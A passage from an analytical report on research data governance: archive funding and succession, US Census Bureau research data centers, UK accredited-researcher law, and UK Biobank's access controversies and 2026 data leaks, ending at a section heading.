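TAIR's managers first looked for corporate sponsors because they wanted to keep the database free and open without a login. Two agricultural companies and a research institute signed up, according to Phoenix Bioinformatics' *Historical Record of Discussion on Transition to Subscriptions*. The sponsorships evidently didn't raise enough money. In 2013 the remaining staff founded a nonprofit, Phoenix Bioinformatics, which took over the database and began requiring subscriptions that October. One early customer,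 the University of California, Davis, signed a three-year agreement starting in April 2014.

In *Celebrating 25 years of The Arabidopsis Information Resource* (2024), Phoenix Bioinformatics claimed that TAIR had thrived under the new model, citing weekly additions of data, a rebuilt website and new work on the Arabidopsis genome. Phoenix is not a neutral judge, but the database has now run for about as long without NSF's money as it did with it. However, biologists who used to browse it for free may now need an institution that pays for access.

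### What a succession agreement can rescue

In a succession agreement, one archive promises to take over another's collection if the other closes. The archives can also copy each other's data in advance, so that a sudden closure doesn't destroy the only copy. The Data Preservation Alliance for the Social Sciences (Data-PASS), a partnership of American archives, takes this approach.

A copy of an archive's data is of little use to a successor that has no right to distribute it. *Hope for the Best, Plan for the Worst* (Recker, Pegelow and colleagues, 2026) recommends putting a clause in every deposit contract that lets the archive hand the data to a comparable organization. An archive without such a clause may have to trace depositors from decades ago while its staff are leaving. The researchers developed a planning template with colleagues from three German institutions, who met regularly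 for two and a half years. The template covers which datasets an archive most wants to save, what its contracts allow, and whether it may pass on its users' personal details.

Restricted data are the hardest to move. The new archive has to offer access on the same or similar terms and enforce them, so it may need a secure environment and people who can check results. Existing agreements with researchers also complicate a move. The economist studying e-cigarette taxes had an agreement with the University of Michigan. If PATH moved, the new archive would have to take over that agreement or ask her university to sign another, which could interrupt her project.

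Unless the agreement includes money, the successor also has to pay for storage, curation and user support from its own budget, and it may be short of funds too. Strecker and colleagues found three cases in which the repository that took over the data also closed later. In two of them the data moved again, but in the third they could not trace it any further.

For these reasons, a succession agreement protects an archive's files better than its service. It doesn't transfer the staff who know why a variable changed in 1987, or guarantee that anyone will add new data. Many archives may lack even this protection. Recker and colleagues quote an interviewee from an earlier study of repository audits who doubted that most repositories have a plan at all. Managers may also find the subject awkward, because an archive's appeal to depositors depends on their expecting it to last.

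### How long-lived archives kept themselves financed

Eschenfelder and Shankar examined three archives that lasted: ICPSR, the UK Data Archive and LIS, a centre in Luxembourg and New York that makes income data from different countries comparable. They read minutes, contracts and reports up to 2002, interviewed current and former staff, and described one crisis at each archive.

ICPSR had let small colleges join cheaply in groups, with one "hub" university receiving the tapes and passing data on to the rest. Once computer networks let researchers transfer files online, anyone could get data from a friend at a hub without belonging to a group, and ICPSR lost track of who was using which data. It built its own download system with tracking, and in 1999 it restricted the groups to colleges that could not otherwise afford to join.

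Between 1977 and 1986, the UK Data Archive's grants lasted only two years at a time, and in 1984 it got just one year. The University of Essex, which was covering about 45 per cent of the costs, had begun to complain. The archive introduced fees for depositors and for users outside higher education, applied for other grants, and told government departments it could save them money. In 1986 it secured a rolling five-year arrangement, which came with burdensome accounting rules.

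LIS had plenty of users but struggled to obtain data, because national statistical agencies didn't trust an outside body with their citizens' records. Some supplied data for a while and then stopped. LIS introduced stricter application forms and a privacy pledge, wrote software to keep the data secure, and gave data providers a role in its governance. Staff said the problem was never fully solved.

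Eschenfelder and Shankar conclude from these cases that "no institution is indefinitely sustainable". They compare an archive to a gymnast who stays on a beam by constantly making small corrections. A later study by Eschenfelder, Shankar and Downey (2022) followed four social science archives over 40 to 60 years, according to Research Professional News' *“Overlooked” incremental changes could be as important as larger ones*. It found that small changes to existing income sources could matter as much as bold new products.

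This is plausible, but neither study compared survivors with archives that failed. The AHDS, for example, may have made small corrections every year until the AHRC withdrew its funding. Insiders may also remember their successful measures more readily than their luck, and Eschenfelder and Shankar admit that some crises end because of other people's actions.

For *Business models for sustainable research data repositories* (2017), the OECD interviewed the managers of 48 repositories in 18 countries. It advised repositories to work out their costs and decide what they offer to whom, and it favoured charging for deposits and extra services over charging for access. Four years earlier, TAIR had chosen to charge for access. Selling services is still relatively rare among data repositories, according to *Thinking like a business* (Gregory and Strecker, 2026).

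Gregory and Strecker studied Dryad, a repository for data from any field, which recently introduced a new fee structure for publishers and institutions. They interviewed 14 people, 13 of whom were current or former staff or board members. They argue that the new fee structure also changed how Dryad understood its values, its community and its governance.

### Why Roper and TAIR survived

Roper and TAIR had more warning than the other two archives, and both needed the extra time. TAIR used it to try sponsorship, find it insufficient and then build a subscription business. Reserves of a few months, like ICPSR's, would not have lasted through even the sponsorship attempt. But more time alone would probably not have saved the AHDS, because AHRC wanted universities to do the archive's work and JISC would not fund it by itself.

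The bigger difference seems to be that Roper and TAIR could exist apart from their funders. Roper had members and a collection that it could take to Cornell. TAIR's staff set up a new legal body and kept the database running inside it. NBII was a line in a federal agency's budget, and when the government cut that line, no separate organization remained to look for another host.

TAIR also had plant biologists who needed the current version for their daily work, and many of them had universities or employers that could buy a subscription. A historian who wants to consult an old collection of letters once has much less reason to pay. Still, archives with few paying users don't always fail. Strecker and colleagues mention three life-science databases whose users protested when funding was under threat, and all three were still running when the study was written. Public support may be enough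 when a funder is undecided, but AHRC had already announced its decision when the AHDS's users began their petition.

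## How do US research data centers admit outsiders to confidential records?

Unlike the archives described so far, the US Census Bureau can't pass on its records of individual people and businesses, because the law that governs it, Title 13 of the US Code, allows only its sworn staff to examine them. The Bureau therefore swears in outside researchers as temporary staff and has them work in secure environments called Federal Statistical Research Data Centers.

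The first center opened in Boston in 1994 (New York City Independent Budget Office, *Changes in Federal Data Access*, 2025). The network had 20 centers and about 700 researchers when the Census Bureau (2015) announced a new one in Wisconsin. It now has 37 centers (Census Bureau, *Federal Statistical Research Data Centers*). Universities host many of them, but the Census Bureau announced that NSF also helped pay for one at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas.

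Each center has terminals without hard drives, and the data stay on the Bureau's servers. If a host withdrew, its researchers would have to work elsewhere, but the Bureau would not have to move any data.

### An outsider with an employee's duties

Title 13 allows the Census Bureau to take on temporary staff, including people from outside government, as long as they help with work the law assigns to the Bureau. They must first swear to follow the same secrecy rules as regular employees. The Bureau calls this position Special Sworn Status.

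A researcher who has been sworn in may use the records only for statistical purposes, meaning to describe groups. She may not publish anything that identifies a person or business, or show individual records to anyone who hasn't been sworn in. These duties last for life, even if she leaves research. The version of the oath that the Census Bureau published for its employees applies "either during or after employment".

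Breaking it is a crime under section 214 of Title 13, punishable by up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $5,000, or both. However, *The Researcher Handbook* (Census Bureau, 2026) puts the maximum fine at $250,000. The Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data* (2025) explains that a general federal law on fines may override the lower figure, but doesn't treat the point as settled.

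The Bureau has milder penalties for less serious breaches. The first time a researcher emails a colleague an uncleared result that a reviewer would have approved, the Bureau suspends her and sends a warning letter, normally with a copy to her dean or head of department. After a second offence she can't apply for a new project for a year, and after a third she can never return. If the result was confidential, the Bureau suspends her status at once and may ban her for life or refer the case to the Department of Justice.

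The Bureau may also close a center that has two breaches within 12 months, so one careless researcher can put her colleagues' projects at risk.

### Proving a benefit to the Bureau

The law lets the Bureau use temporary staff only to assist its work, so a project that uses the Bureau's data must benefit the Bureau's own data programmes. The handbook states that nobody has a "right" to appointment and that the Bureau swears in researchers to further its own agenda.

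An economist studying why some factories pay more than others, for example, has to explain how her project would benefit the Census Bureau. She might offer to look for errors in its survey of manufacturers or develop a better way to fill in missing answers. This requirement doesn't apply to projects that use only another agency's data, such as health records.

Most of the Bureau's business data contain federal tax information, according to its guidance for applicants. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) may share this information only for structuring the census and for related statistical work, so both the IRS and the Bureau have to approve a project that uses it.

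The benefit test gives the Bureau something in return for admitting researchers. Each project must produce at least one working paper and one technical report. The report must explain the benefit in enough detail for Bureau staff to reproduce it. But a valuable study can fail the test because it does not help the agency that holds the data. An agency with this much discretion could also turn down a project it disliked for other reasons, and the applicant would find that hard to prove.

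The test may be easier to pass than it sounds. When a project ends, the researcher has to certify what benefits she delivered. The handbook says that for many projects this certification is largely the original proposal rewritten in the past tense, because most projects deliver the proposed benefits. A researcher who couldn't deliver a benefit has to explain why. But this evidence covers only projects that the Bureau approved, and some researchers may never have applied because they couldn't think of a benefit to offer.

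### From proposal to first login

The researcher first talks to the administrator of her chosen center, who helps with the proposal and can explain the fees. She then applies through the federal statistical agencies' shared website. She must list the datasets she needs, any outside data she wants to add, and everyone on the team, including people who will never enter a center. Reviewers consider whether the project is feasible, has scientific merit and benefits the Bureau.

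After approval, a researcher gives her fingerprints, undergoes a background investigation and takes an oath. She must also complete training on confidentiality, tax data and computer security every year. Even researchers who don't use tax data must take the tax course, because they might accidentally see some at the center.

The review time limits below come from *How long does it take to review an application?* by the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), and the expected range comes from the Congressional Research Service. The estimate for sworn status is older and less formal because it comes from slides for an event at UT Dallas (2020).

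| Stage | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Review of a proposal for one agency's data | No more than 12 weeks | NCSES |
| Review by several agencies | Up to 24 weeks expected | Congressional Research Service |
| Review that also needs a state's approval | No limit | NCSES |
| Special Sworn Status | About two months, longer for non-citizens | UT Dallas |
| Release of results | At least six weeks | Census Bureau |

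These stages happen one after another. A team working through America's DataHub Consortium, which brings organizations together to improve the use of federal data, reported that the Census Bureau would not start security clearances until it had approved the project. The team included Census staff but still had to apply as outsiders, and any change to the application caused further delay.

A researcher who needs one agency's data could therefore wait about five months between submitting her proposal and logging in, or more than seven if several agencies had to approve it. Getting her first results out would take at least another six weeks. Some reviews will finish well within the limit, but ICPSR's usual times for both steps are much shorter.

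### Working in the room

Except in an emergency, a researcher may not let anyone else into the room, including cleaners, security guards and colleagues who have forgotten their badges. She can't use the internet or bring in a laptop or memory stick. She may keep her phone and listen to music she downloaded beforehand.

She also can't discuss uncleared results outside a secure Bureau facility, even with a sworn member of her own team. Revealing that a particular company appears in the data counts as a disclosure, because it can show that the company filed a tax return.

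The Bureau allows remote work only for certain researchers and projects. It would save them the trip to a center, but it would not shorten the review of the proposal or the results.

The approved proposal also limits what she can study. If she has a new idea halfway through, she has to show that it falls within the project, ask for a wider scope, or write another proposal. The Bureau rarely widens a project's scope and won't do so more than twice. It doesn't release results on topics it hasn't approved.

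### Getting results out

The Bureau calls its output checking disclosure avoidance review. The researcher submits her results with a memo and statistics on the sample behind each estimate. For data on people, the sample must contain a minimum number of people or households. For business data, the sample must contain enough firms and establishments, and a few large firms must not account for too much of it.

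Reviewers also consider results together. Two tables may each be harmless, but someone could subtract one from the other and learn about the few people who appear in only one of them. The Bureau therefore keeps a running total of what each project has released, so a researcher can't avoid closer scrutiny by splitting a large request into small ones. The Bureau prefers statistical models to detailed tables and strongly discourages requests for results that won't be published.

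A researcher who needs results for a conference can get them released faster by asking to release only whether each effect is positive or negative and whether it is statistically significant. This also leaves her freer to change her sample later, since she hasn't yet published exact numbers that someone could compare with the new ones.

The Bureau withholds a researcher's final results until she has certified the project's benefits. If a journal later asks for more analysis, she can apply to reopen the project up to twice, for up to a year each time.

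### Who pays

The Census Bureau doesn't charge researchers directly for its data. Host organizations reimburse it for the center's administrator, the review of results and some related costs, and they may pass these costs on to researchers as access fees. The Census Bureau's *FSRDC Network Fees* doesn't list the amount a host pays. Each center sets its own charges, so a professor who changes universities may pay a different price.

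Other agencies charge their own fees. The National Center for Health Statistics charges at least $3,000 for a project and may charge another $1,800 for sworn status, so a new researcher could owe the agency $4,800 before paying the research data center anything. The Bureau of Economic Analysis charges a flat annual fee for access.

### What the centers have made possible

By April 2025, outside researchers had completed or were working on more than 600 projects with the Census Bureau's restricted data. The Independent Budget Office gives two examples. A team led by Raj Chetty and John Friedman used census records and 21 years of tax returns to study how adults' earnings and incarceration rates vary with their parents' income, race and gender. David Card, Jesse Rothstein and Moises Yi used the earnings reports that employers send to state unemployment agencies to study how pay changes when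 workers move to other industries and firms. Researchers could hardly have done either study with public files, which leave out the details needed to link a person's records.

### Who is left out

Distance is a barrier, since 37 centers can't be close to every US university. Researchers at Virginia Tech, for example, may have to travel several hours to Georgetown University in Washington. Virginia Tech's *Restricted Microdata Program* offers them up to $5,000 towards travel, data fees and students' wages, but a researcher at a poorer college may have no such help.

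Anyone who works in a center must have lived in the United States for at least three of the past five years. Foreign nationals can qualify, and US citizens are not exempt, so an American who has just spent three years in London would not qualify. Researchers abroad can join a team, but they can work only with results that the Bureau has cleared.

Even eligible people may not apply. America's DataHub Consortium (2023) invited proposals for widening the range of people who use the centers. A later study for the consortium had trouble recruiting non-profit and government groups for its survey and focus groups, and the researchers concluded that these groups didn't seem to find the centers relevant to them. The wait for access may be one reason, since a charity responding to a bill in the state legislature can't wait five months.

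### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

All 13 main federal statistical agencies have lost staff since January 2025, according to *2026 Midyear Update*, a report for the American Statistical Association (Pierson, Bowen and colleagues, 2026). The government dismissed recent recruits, laid off others, offered buyouts and ordered people back to the office. Researchers have been able to use the centers to request data from the five agencies in the table.

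| Agency | Staff, fiscal 2024 | Staff, fiscal 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | 13,232 | 10,683 | −19% |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | 2,321 | 1,846 | −20% |
| Bureau of Economic Analysis | 473 | 374 | −21% |
| National Center for Health Statistics | 451 | 368 | −18% |
| National Center for Education Statistics | about 100 | 12 | −88% |

The Census Bureau's figure includes part-time field staff, so it doesn't show how many of the people who run the centers or check results have left. The Bureau lost 13 per cent of its staff, measured in full-time equivalents. It has started hiring again and had 82 more employees in July 2026 than in June.

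It is also short of permanent leaders. The post of associate director for research and methodology was vacant in July 2026, and in February the handbook named two acting co-directors for the centers. The Bureau's total budget rose by 8 per cent in fiscal 2026, largely to prepare for the 2030 census, but Congress cut funding for its regular surveys by 3 per cent.

The clearest effect on access has been at other agencies. The education statistics center has stopped accepting applications and paused its review of those it already had, according to NSF's *Standard Application Process (SAP) Portal Applicant User Guide* (2026). With 12 employees left, it may have nobody to review them. The IRS's statistics division has also stopped taking proposals for its own research programme. By December 2025, the agency that runs the national survey on drug use had stopped accepting new proposals, according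 to the Independent Budget Office.

The Census Bureau has kept its centers open and still publishes instructions for new proposals. Having fewer staff may have slowed its reviews, but the staffing figures alone can't show that. The government shutdown was probably more disruptive while it lasted. The Bureau furloughed most of its staff from 1 October 2025, according to The Census Project's *October 2025 Census Project Update* (2025), a newsletter for people who use census data. Nothing can leave a center without approval from Bureau staff, so the release of results presumably stopped or slowed sharply.

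A policy change in 2026 may last longer. On 4 June the Department of Commerce, the Bureau's parent department, issued an order limiting how its agencies protect confidentiality, according to The Census Project's *June 2026 Census Project Update* (2026). Pierson and colleagues explain that the agencies may still merge categories or withhold figures but may no longer add noise (small random changes to the numbers). Noise makes figures less accurate but can let the Bureau release estimates it would otherwise have to withhold.

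The handbook, which predates the order, often requires adding noise to estimates about areas with fewer people than the least populous state, which includes most American counties. If the order covers researchers' results, a researcher comparing counties might have to combine some into larger areas or leave some out. The order may not cover those results, because the Bureau doesn't count researchers' papers among its official data products.

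## What changes when the law says who is an accredited researcher?

The US Census Bureau grants researchers Special Sworn Status and also owns the data they want to use. British law separates these roles. Under Part 5, Chapter 5 of the UK's *Digital Economy Act 2017*, the UK Statistics Authority, which oversees official statistics, decides who can become an accredited researcher, meaning someone approved under a statute to use restricted data. But the public body that holds the records, such as the tax office, still decides whether to release them.

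A year later, the US passed the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018, usually called the Evidence Act. It requires agencies to share data with the government's statistical agencies, but it doesn't create a status that an outside researcher can take from one agency to another.

### People, projects and places

The British Act lets public authorities release records for research if six conditions are met. Someone must first remove identifying details so that nobody is reasonably likely to work out which people or companies the records describe. Everyone who prepares, receives or uses the data needs accreditation, and so does the research. Those who prepare the data must also guard against leaks and take account of a code of practice, which Parliament approved in July 2018.

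| | Researchers | Projects | Secure environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accredited so far | More than 6,400 | Nearly 1,300 | 12 |
| Main requirements | Research qualifications or experience, sometimes a training course | Public interest, legality, ethics, openness, a suitable choice of data | Security, technical capacity, skilled staff, published data policies |
| Term under the 2026 proposals | Five years by default | Up to five years | Up to five years |

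The requirements come from the UK Statistics Authority's *Accessing Data via the Research Accreditation Framework*. The numbers come from the Authority's *Digital Economy Act 2017* (2026), a consultation on new criteria running from 31 July to 23 October 2026. The numbers cover all approvals since the scheme began, so some of the 6,400 people have probably stopped using it.

Separating the three approvals saves repeated work. A researcher qualifies once and keeps her status for her next project, and the Authority inspects a secure environment once for everyone who uses it. Only the project needs a new approval each time. Some environments are accredited for just one function, such as National Records of Scotland, which prepares data. The UK Data Service may both prepare data and give researchers access to them.

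The Act requires that research be in the public interest and that anyone preparing data be a "fit and proper person", but it leaves most other criteria to the UK Statistics Authority. Under the criteria the Authority now proposes, a researcher would need a degree with some training in research methods, or two years of applied research experience. This is much less demanding than ICPSR's requirement of a terminal degree. Someone still acquiring the skills could work under an accredited supervisor.

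The proposals also list challenging existing research, including official statistics, as one way a project can serve the public interest. An economist who suspects that a department's figures are wrong could therefore qualify on that ground alone, but at the US Census Bureau she would have to explain how her project helped the Bureau.

### From application to access

A researcher applies through the secure environment where she wants to work. Its staff check the application against a standard list. The Authority accredits projects that clearly comply and refers harder cases to its Research Accreditation Panel.

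The UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel* (2026) sets out the panel's terms of reference, which require at least six members to be independent senior researchers and at least three to represent government bodies that supply data. Members have five working days to review a project by correspondence, and all those assigned to it must approve. The chair, Paul Boyle, used to run ESRC.

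Accreditation as a researcher takes about three to five weeks, according to Research Data Scotland's *Researcher approvals and training*. The Authority now lets the UK Data Service approve some project extensions and new team members itself, which has cut the wait for these changes to three working days. But the UK Data Service's *Annual Report 2024–25* also gives waits of 14 to 131 days for its more detailed data, depending on the type of data and the year.

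The panel can control only part of this wait. The Act sets no deadline for a data owner to answer a request, and the panel knows little about what applicants go through. At its December 2025 meeting, Boyle raised researchers' complaints about the data pipeline and noted that nobody regularly collected their feedback, according to the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel minutes 8 December 2025* (2025). The proposed criteria would require secure environments to set reasonable times for preparing data, opening access and checking results, and to monitor whether they meet them, but would not set any times for data owners.

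### Permission to share is not a duty

An accredited researcher with an accredited project may still not get the data. *IDG55450*, a page in the staff manual of the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), states that "the legislation is permissive." Even when the Act allows a release, HMRC has to consider what it would cost and whether it would comply with data protection law.

The panel faced this problem in May 2025, when it held an extra meeting about a project on encouraging business growth. Officials from the Office for National Statistics (ONS) and the business department presented the application, which proposed using HMRC's payroll records, but HMRC had not yet agreed. The Authority's head of legal services told the panel that its rules didn't require the data owner's approval first, according to the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel minutes 15 May 2025*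 (2025).

The panel nevertheless accredited the project only as exploratory, using ONS data, until HMRC agreed. An exploratory project cannot publish its results. Members worried that applicants might use a panel decision to press data owners into releasing data. The June 2026 terms of reference require the owner's approval first, except in rare cases.

Researchers may have to wait a long time for data such as records that link Britain's employers to their employees. Economists can use such records to study whether people earn more because they changed firms or because their firm did well. Card, Rothstein and Yi used American records of this kind in the Census Bureau's centers. The linked data available to British researchers cover only a sample of employers and workers. ADR UK, the ESRC programme that opens government records to researchers, has now agreed with HMRC, ONS and the Department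 for Work and Pensions to build a dataset covering the whole population.

An academic team is due to report by March 2027 on the best starting point, according to ESRC's *ADR UK Academic Lead 2026 to 2031*. The partners hope to release the first data early in the following financial year. The research power came fully into force in May 2018, so accredited researchers will have waited about nine years even if the project stays on schedule.

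Some of this delay is surely technical. The departments have to combine records they collected for different purposes, and there is no published account of HMRC refusing to take part. But HMRC already has a version of the link. Researchers in its secure environment, the Datalab, have published papers based on it, although nobody outside has checked how accurately it matches workers to businesses.

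The Datalab operates under a different law, which allows access only to people HMRC contracts to do research for HMRC's own functions, so accredited status does not give a researcher access. HMRC also acknowledges that the Datalab could not serve many more researchers. Other researchers therefore have to wait until HMRC and its partners agree what they can safely put in an accredited environment.

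### The money behind the British scheme

ADR UK has £168 million for April 2026 to March 2031, or nearly £34 million a year, which is more than five times the UK Data Service's annual award. According to Research Live's *Funding agreed for £168m public sector data scheme*, the money will help support the ONS Secure Research Service, where researchers use many of the linked datasets.

ADR UK's grants achieve some of what the Act doesn't. A department that wants ADR UK to pay for linking its records must make the linked data available in at least one accredited environment that ADR UK funds. ADR UK also pays academics to train users and advise departments. One team can cost up to £2 million over the funding period, of which ESRC pays 80 per cent.

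These grants are probably a better way to get data from a cautious department than another legal power, because they address the cost that HMRC tells its staff to consider. But they work only while the department wants the money, and they end in 2031, whereas the Act has no end date.

### The American duty to share

When a statistical agency asks another federal agency for data to develop evidence, the Evidence Act requires the other agency to provide them as far as is practicable. This requirement does not apply when another statute forbids the sharing and leaves the agency no discretion.

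The British and American laws remove different obstacles. A British department that releases data under the Digital Economy Act doesn't breach a duty of confidence or most other legal restrictions, though it must still obey the laws on data protection and surveillance. It can also refuse to release the data. An American agency has less freedom to refuse, but it must still follow any older law that prohibits sharing.

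Britain's permission also has a large gap, because it excludes records that public bodies hold for health services or adult social care. UK Biobank, which holds volunteers' health data, also approves researchers outside the scheme.

The American duty helps statistical agencies directly but outside researchers only indirectly. An agency that obtains more data can produce better datasets, but an economist who wants to use them still has to apply like anyone else. EU law on large online platforms goes further, since it can require a company to give data to researchers a regulator has vetted.

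Researchers apply through the Standard Application Process, which the agencies created in response to the Evidence Act. It covers 13 statistical agencies and three smaller units, which must judge applications by the same criteria and may add criteria only when a law or regulation requires it. According to NSF's guide for applicants, agencies can ask for more time to review an application, and the time an applicant spends making changes doesn't count toward the limit.

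The common criteria still leave agencies a good deal of discretion. An agency may reject a project that could harm its ability to do its job or collect data. It could reasonably use this criterion to exclude a study that would alarm people into refusing the next survey, but it might also use it to exclude a study that would merely embarrass the agency.

Eligibility depends on the agency too. The Bureau of Economic Analysis requires US citizenship, while the Census Bureau requires three years' residence. The National Agricultural Statistics Service doesn't let graduate students lead projects. A foreign economist at an American university might therefore qualify for one dataset in her application but not another. Each agency may also require its own training, agreements and background checks after approval.

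### A new portal and two closed doors

ICPSR built the first website for these applications, ResearchDataGov.org. In 2026 the agencies moved to a new portal built by Mathematica, a research company. *A New SAP Portal is Coming!* (2026), a Standard Application Process newsletter for users, announced a freeze from 26 May until the launch on 15 June. During that time, researchers couldn't start or edit applications, and agencies couldn't decide on those they had already received.

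The change was fairly simple because the portal is a broker that stores only applications and descriptions of datasets. The agencies could replace ICPSR without moving confidential records or asking depositors for new agreements. ESRC had much less freedom to replace Essex in 2012, because the archive there held the data itself. An agency that pays for a broker can change contractors more easily, which makes the broker's position less secure.

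The guide to the new portal opens with notices about the paused education statistics applications and the tax agency's Joint Statistical Research Program. The tax agency has postponed the program's 2025 round and gives no date for reconsidering it.

The Evidence Act created the common process, but it has not kept these two routes open. Even when a law sets criteria and deadlines for applications, someone still has to review them. Researchers who need the education data currently cannot request it through the official portal.

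### What statute adds to contract

Much of the British scheme could exist without a statute, since ICPSR already uses contracts to approve researchers, inspect secure environments at their universities and punish breaches. But a contract binds only those who sign it, whereas under the Digital Economy Act, someone who receives identifying information from a researcher can commit an offence by passing it on, even if they never signed an agreement.

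For most data, the maximum penalty for unlawful disclosure is two years in prison, a fine or both. Prosecutors have to show that the researcher knew the disclosure was unlawful or was reckless about it. For HMRC's data, they don't have to prove knowledge or recklessness, though she has a defence if she reasonably believed that the disclosure was lawful or that the information was already lawfully public. The HMRC rules also lack the general rules' exceptions for whistleblowing and journalism in the public interest.

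The threat of prison may reassure the public and cautious departments more than it deters researchers, who worry more about losing access. Accreditation makes that loss more serious because the Authority can withdraw a person's status and, under the proposed criteria, could tell every accredited environment that it had done so. An archive that relies on contracts can usually ban someone only from its own data.

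A shared status is also useful to organizations that the Act doesn't cover. From 30 October 2025, Scotland's Researcher Access Service required applicants to have accredited status, according to Research Data Scotland's *Accredited researcher status introduced for Researcher Access Service applications* (2025). In December 2025 the panel supported a plan to use the Act's framework to accredit the NHS's secure environments. The health secretary would grant that accreditation, which would not cover researchers or projects.

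The proposed criteria would prohibit access to the data from outside the UK, so an accredited researcher who moved to Paris would have to return to use it.

The Act requires the UK Statistics Authority to publish registers of accredited people and organizations. Its *Public Registers* (2026) also lists projects, with the researchers and data involved. An archive could publish similar lists voluntarily, but it could also stop if a depositor objected. The American agencies disclose more about refusals. For each application they reject, they must report the datasets requested and the criteria the applicant failed to meet. Over time, these reports could show whether one agency rejects far more projects than the others.

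British applicants can appeal, but only if the panel departed from its procedures or there was some other serious irregularity. They can't win by arguing that the panel misjudged the public benefit. Two of the three people who hear the appeal are members of the original panel, including its chair, so they are not very independent of those who made the decision.

The Authority publishes reasons when its panel rejects a project, but the data owner normally decides before the application reaches the panel. A researcher whom HMRC turns down therefore has no panel decision to appeal, and her project is unlikely to appear in the published list of rejections. The data owner's decision matters most to her, and the law gives her little more there than a contract would.

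## Why did UK Biobank's access system come under dispute?

UK Biobank is a charity that decides for itself who may study the health data of its 500,000 volunteers, rather than using Britain's accredited researcher scheme. It holds researchers to its terms by contract, and until 2024 it let most of them download copies of the data. Critics first objected to some of the users, including insurers, Chinese institutions and, allegedly, a group promoting theories about race. The downloaded copies became a bigger problem in 2026, when news broke that volunteers' data had appeared on public code websites and then for sale on a Chinese marketplace.

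### One route for everyone

UK Biobank recruited its volunteers between 2006 and 2010. They answered questions about their health and habits, gave samples, and agreed to let the charity follow them through their health records. They also agreed that researchers anywhere in the world, in universities or industry, could use the data on equal terms. This account comes from the report of the Oversight Committee, which UK Biobank's board set up to review the 2026 leak (UK Biobank, 2026).

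The board includes people from the main funders, among them the medical charity Wellcome and the publicly funded Medical Research Council. Volunteers have an advisory group but no vote, so their main power is to withdraw.

An institution that wants access to UK Biobank's data must have a record of health research and must not be in a country under British, American or EU sanctions. Staff check each researcher's background. The institution then describes its project and confirms that the work is health-related and in the public interest. Ethox, an ethics centre in Oxford, and an Access Committee led by the board both review applications. The committee refers some of them to the charity's ethics advisers or to a group of volunteers for comment.

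Approved institutions sign a three-year contract called a Material Transfer Agreement. UK Biobank refuses to negotiate the contract's wording, which avoids the months of delay that ICPSR's applicants can face. Researchers must publish their findings and return their results to UK Biobank for others to use.

Researchers pay a fee based on the tier of data they need, plus charges for storage and computing on the charity's online platform. These payments don't cover everything. Wellcome gave £20 million to set up the platform and later paid for computing credits, and the company that hosts it donates some of the storage.

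At first, UK Biobank gave researchers only the data they needed for a specific question. In 2016–17 it began supplying broad datasets for exploratory work. This suited genetics, where researchers often search for links they can't predict, but each copy then contained much more data that could leak.

### Insurers, race science and China

After The Observer and The Guardian published critical stories about insurance companies' use of the data, 31 volunteers withdrew. Someone who gave blood to help cure disease may understandably not want an insurer to use it to predict which customers will be expensive. UK Biobank can reply that volunteers agreed to industrial users and that insurers don't receive names, so they can't look up an applicant. Withholding names protects individual volunteers, but an insurer could still use findings from half a million people to raise prices for everyone with a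 certain condition. The Access Committee would have to decide whether such research is in the public interest.

In October 2024, The Guardian published claims that a group promoting "race science" had obtained UK Biobank's data. Jabeer Butt, head of the Race Equality Foundation, compared the group's ideology to the racism that once justified slavery and colonialism, according to Digital Health News' *UK Biobank refutes claim that ‘race science’ group accessed data* (2024). UK Biobank replied that its access procedures were working and that the group had most likely used public summary data. Journals require authors to publish these statistics, which describe many people at once, such as how strongly a gene is linked to a disease.

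UK Biobank's explanation is plausible. In 2026 a contractor for the charity obtained five datasets linked to the Chinese listings, and four were public summary data. But researchers on more than 4,000 projects had downloaded participants' records by 2024, so the charity could hardly be sure that nobody had passed on a copy. If its explanation is right, better vetting would not have helped, because anyone can download summary data.

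The dispute over China caused more withdrawals. UK Biobank had sought Chinese users, and in 2019 the head of the Medical Research Council and a senior Wellcome official attended a meeting in Beijing to encourage them. After critical press coverage of researchers in China using the data, 166 volunteers withdrew. In the charity's defence, volunteers had agreed to international use, and it had discussed certain categories of applicants with the government's security advisers.

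Since then the government has taken a firmer position. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), published in July, sets out what publicly funded holders of genetic data should consider when people outside the UK apply for access.

### Family doctors' records

Hospital records miss much of the illness that family doctors (GPs) treat. In February 2026 the government approved the use of coded GP records, which list diagnoses and treatments as standard codes. It expected this to double the number of recorded cases of conditions such as arthritis and dementia, according to Digital Health News' *UK Biobank to get access to GP patient data for research* (2026). NHS England, which runs the health service in England, took on legal responsibility for the data, which presumably reassured GPs who did not want that responsibility themselves.

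Henrys reported in *GP data ‘game changer’ in research projects* that Rory Collins, UK Biobank's chief executive, called access to the records "a game changer". The volunteers had already consented to researchers using their health records, so the dispute was mainly about whether UK Biobank could keep those records safe.

In March 2026, the privacy campaign group medConfidential wrote in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* that UK Biobank's platform seemed to have no output checking and that nobody independent had assessed it against the Five Safes. UK Biobank's own review later confirmed that the platform had no output checking.

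NHS England had found smaller faults. Its 2025 audit noted that UK Biobank's documents left out the charity's duty to tell NHS England immediately about a security incident. UK Biobank held a recognized security certificate, according to BSI's *Certificate of Registration*, but it covered how the charity managed data, not what researchers did with their copies.

In 2025 the government, NHS England and UK Biobank agreed to keep GP records off the platform until it had output checking. UK Biobank had not yet released those records when the leak was discovered, so this condition probably did more to protect them than any vetting of researchers.

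### Data in public code

Medical journals commonly require authors to publish their analysis code. Many researchers publish it on the website GitHub, and some accidentally uploaded participants' data with the code. The Guardian reported in March 2026 that this had happened repeatedly, according to Help Net Security's *500,000 UK volunteers’ medical data listed for sale on Alibaba* (2026). Anyone who found the files could copy them before UK Biobank had them removed.

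The files contained no names or addresses, but someone might still identify a person by combining the data with other information. UK Biobank says it knows of no one who has identified a volunteer without the volunteer's cooperation. This is weak evidence of safety, since a person who recognized a neighbour in the data would have little reason to tell UK Biobank. The Oversight Committee also found a lack of hard evidence about the risk and recommended commissioning outside research.

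These accidents fit the finding by Desai and colleagues that most breaches by academics are mistakes. They were possible only because researchers had their own copies of the data. Someone who works only on a secure platform has no data file on her computer to upload with her code.

### Three listings on a marketplace
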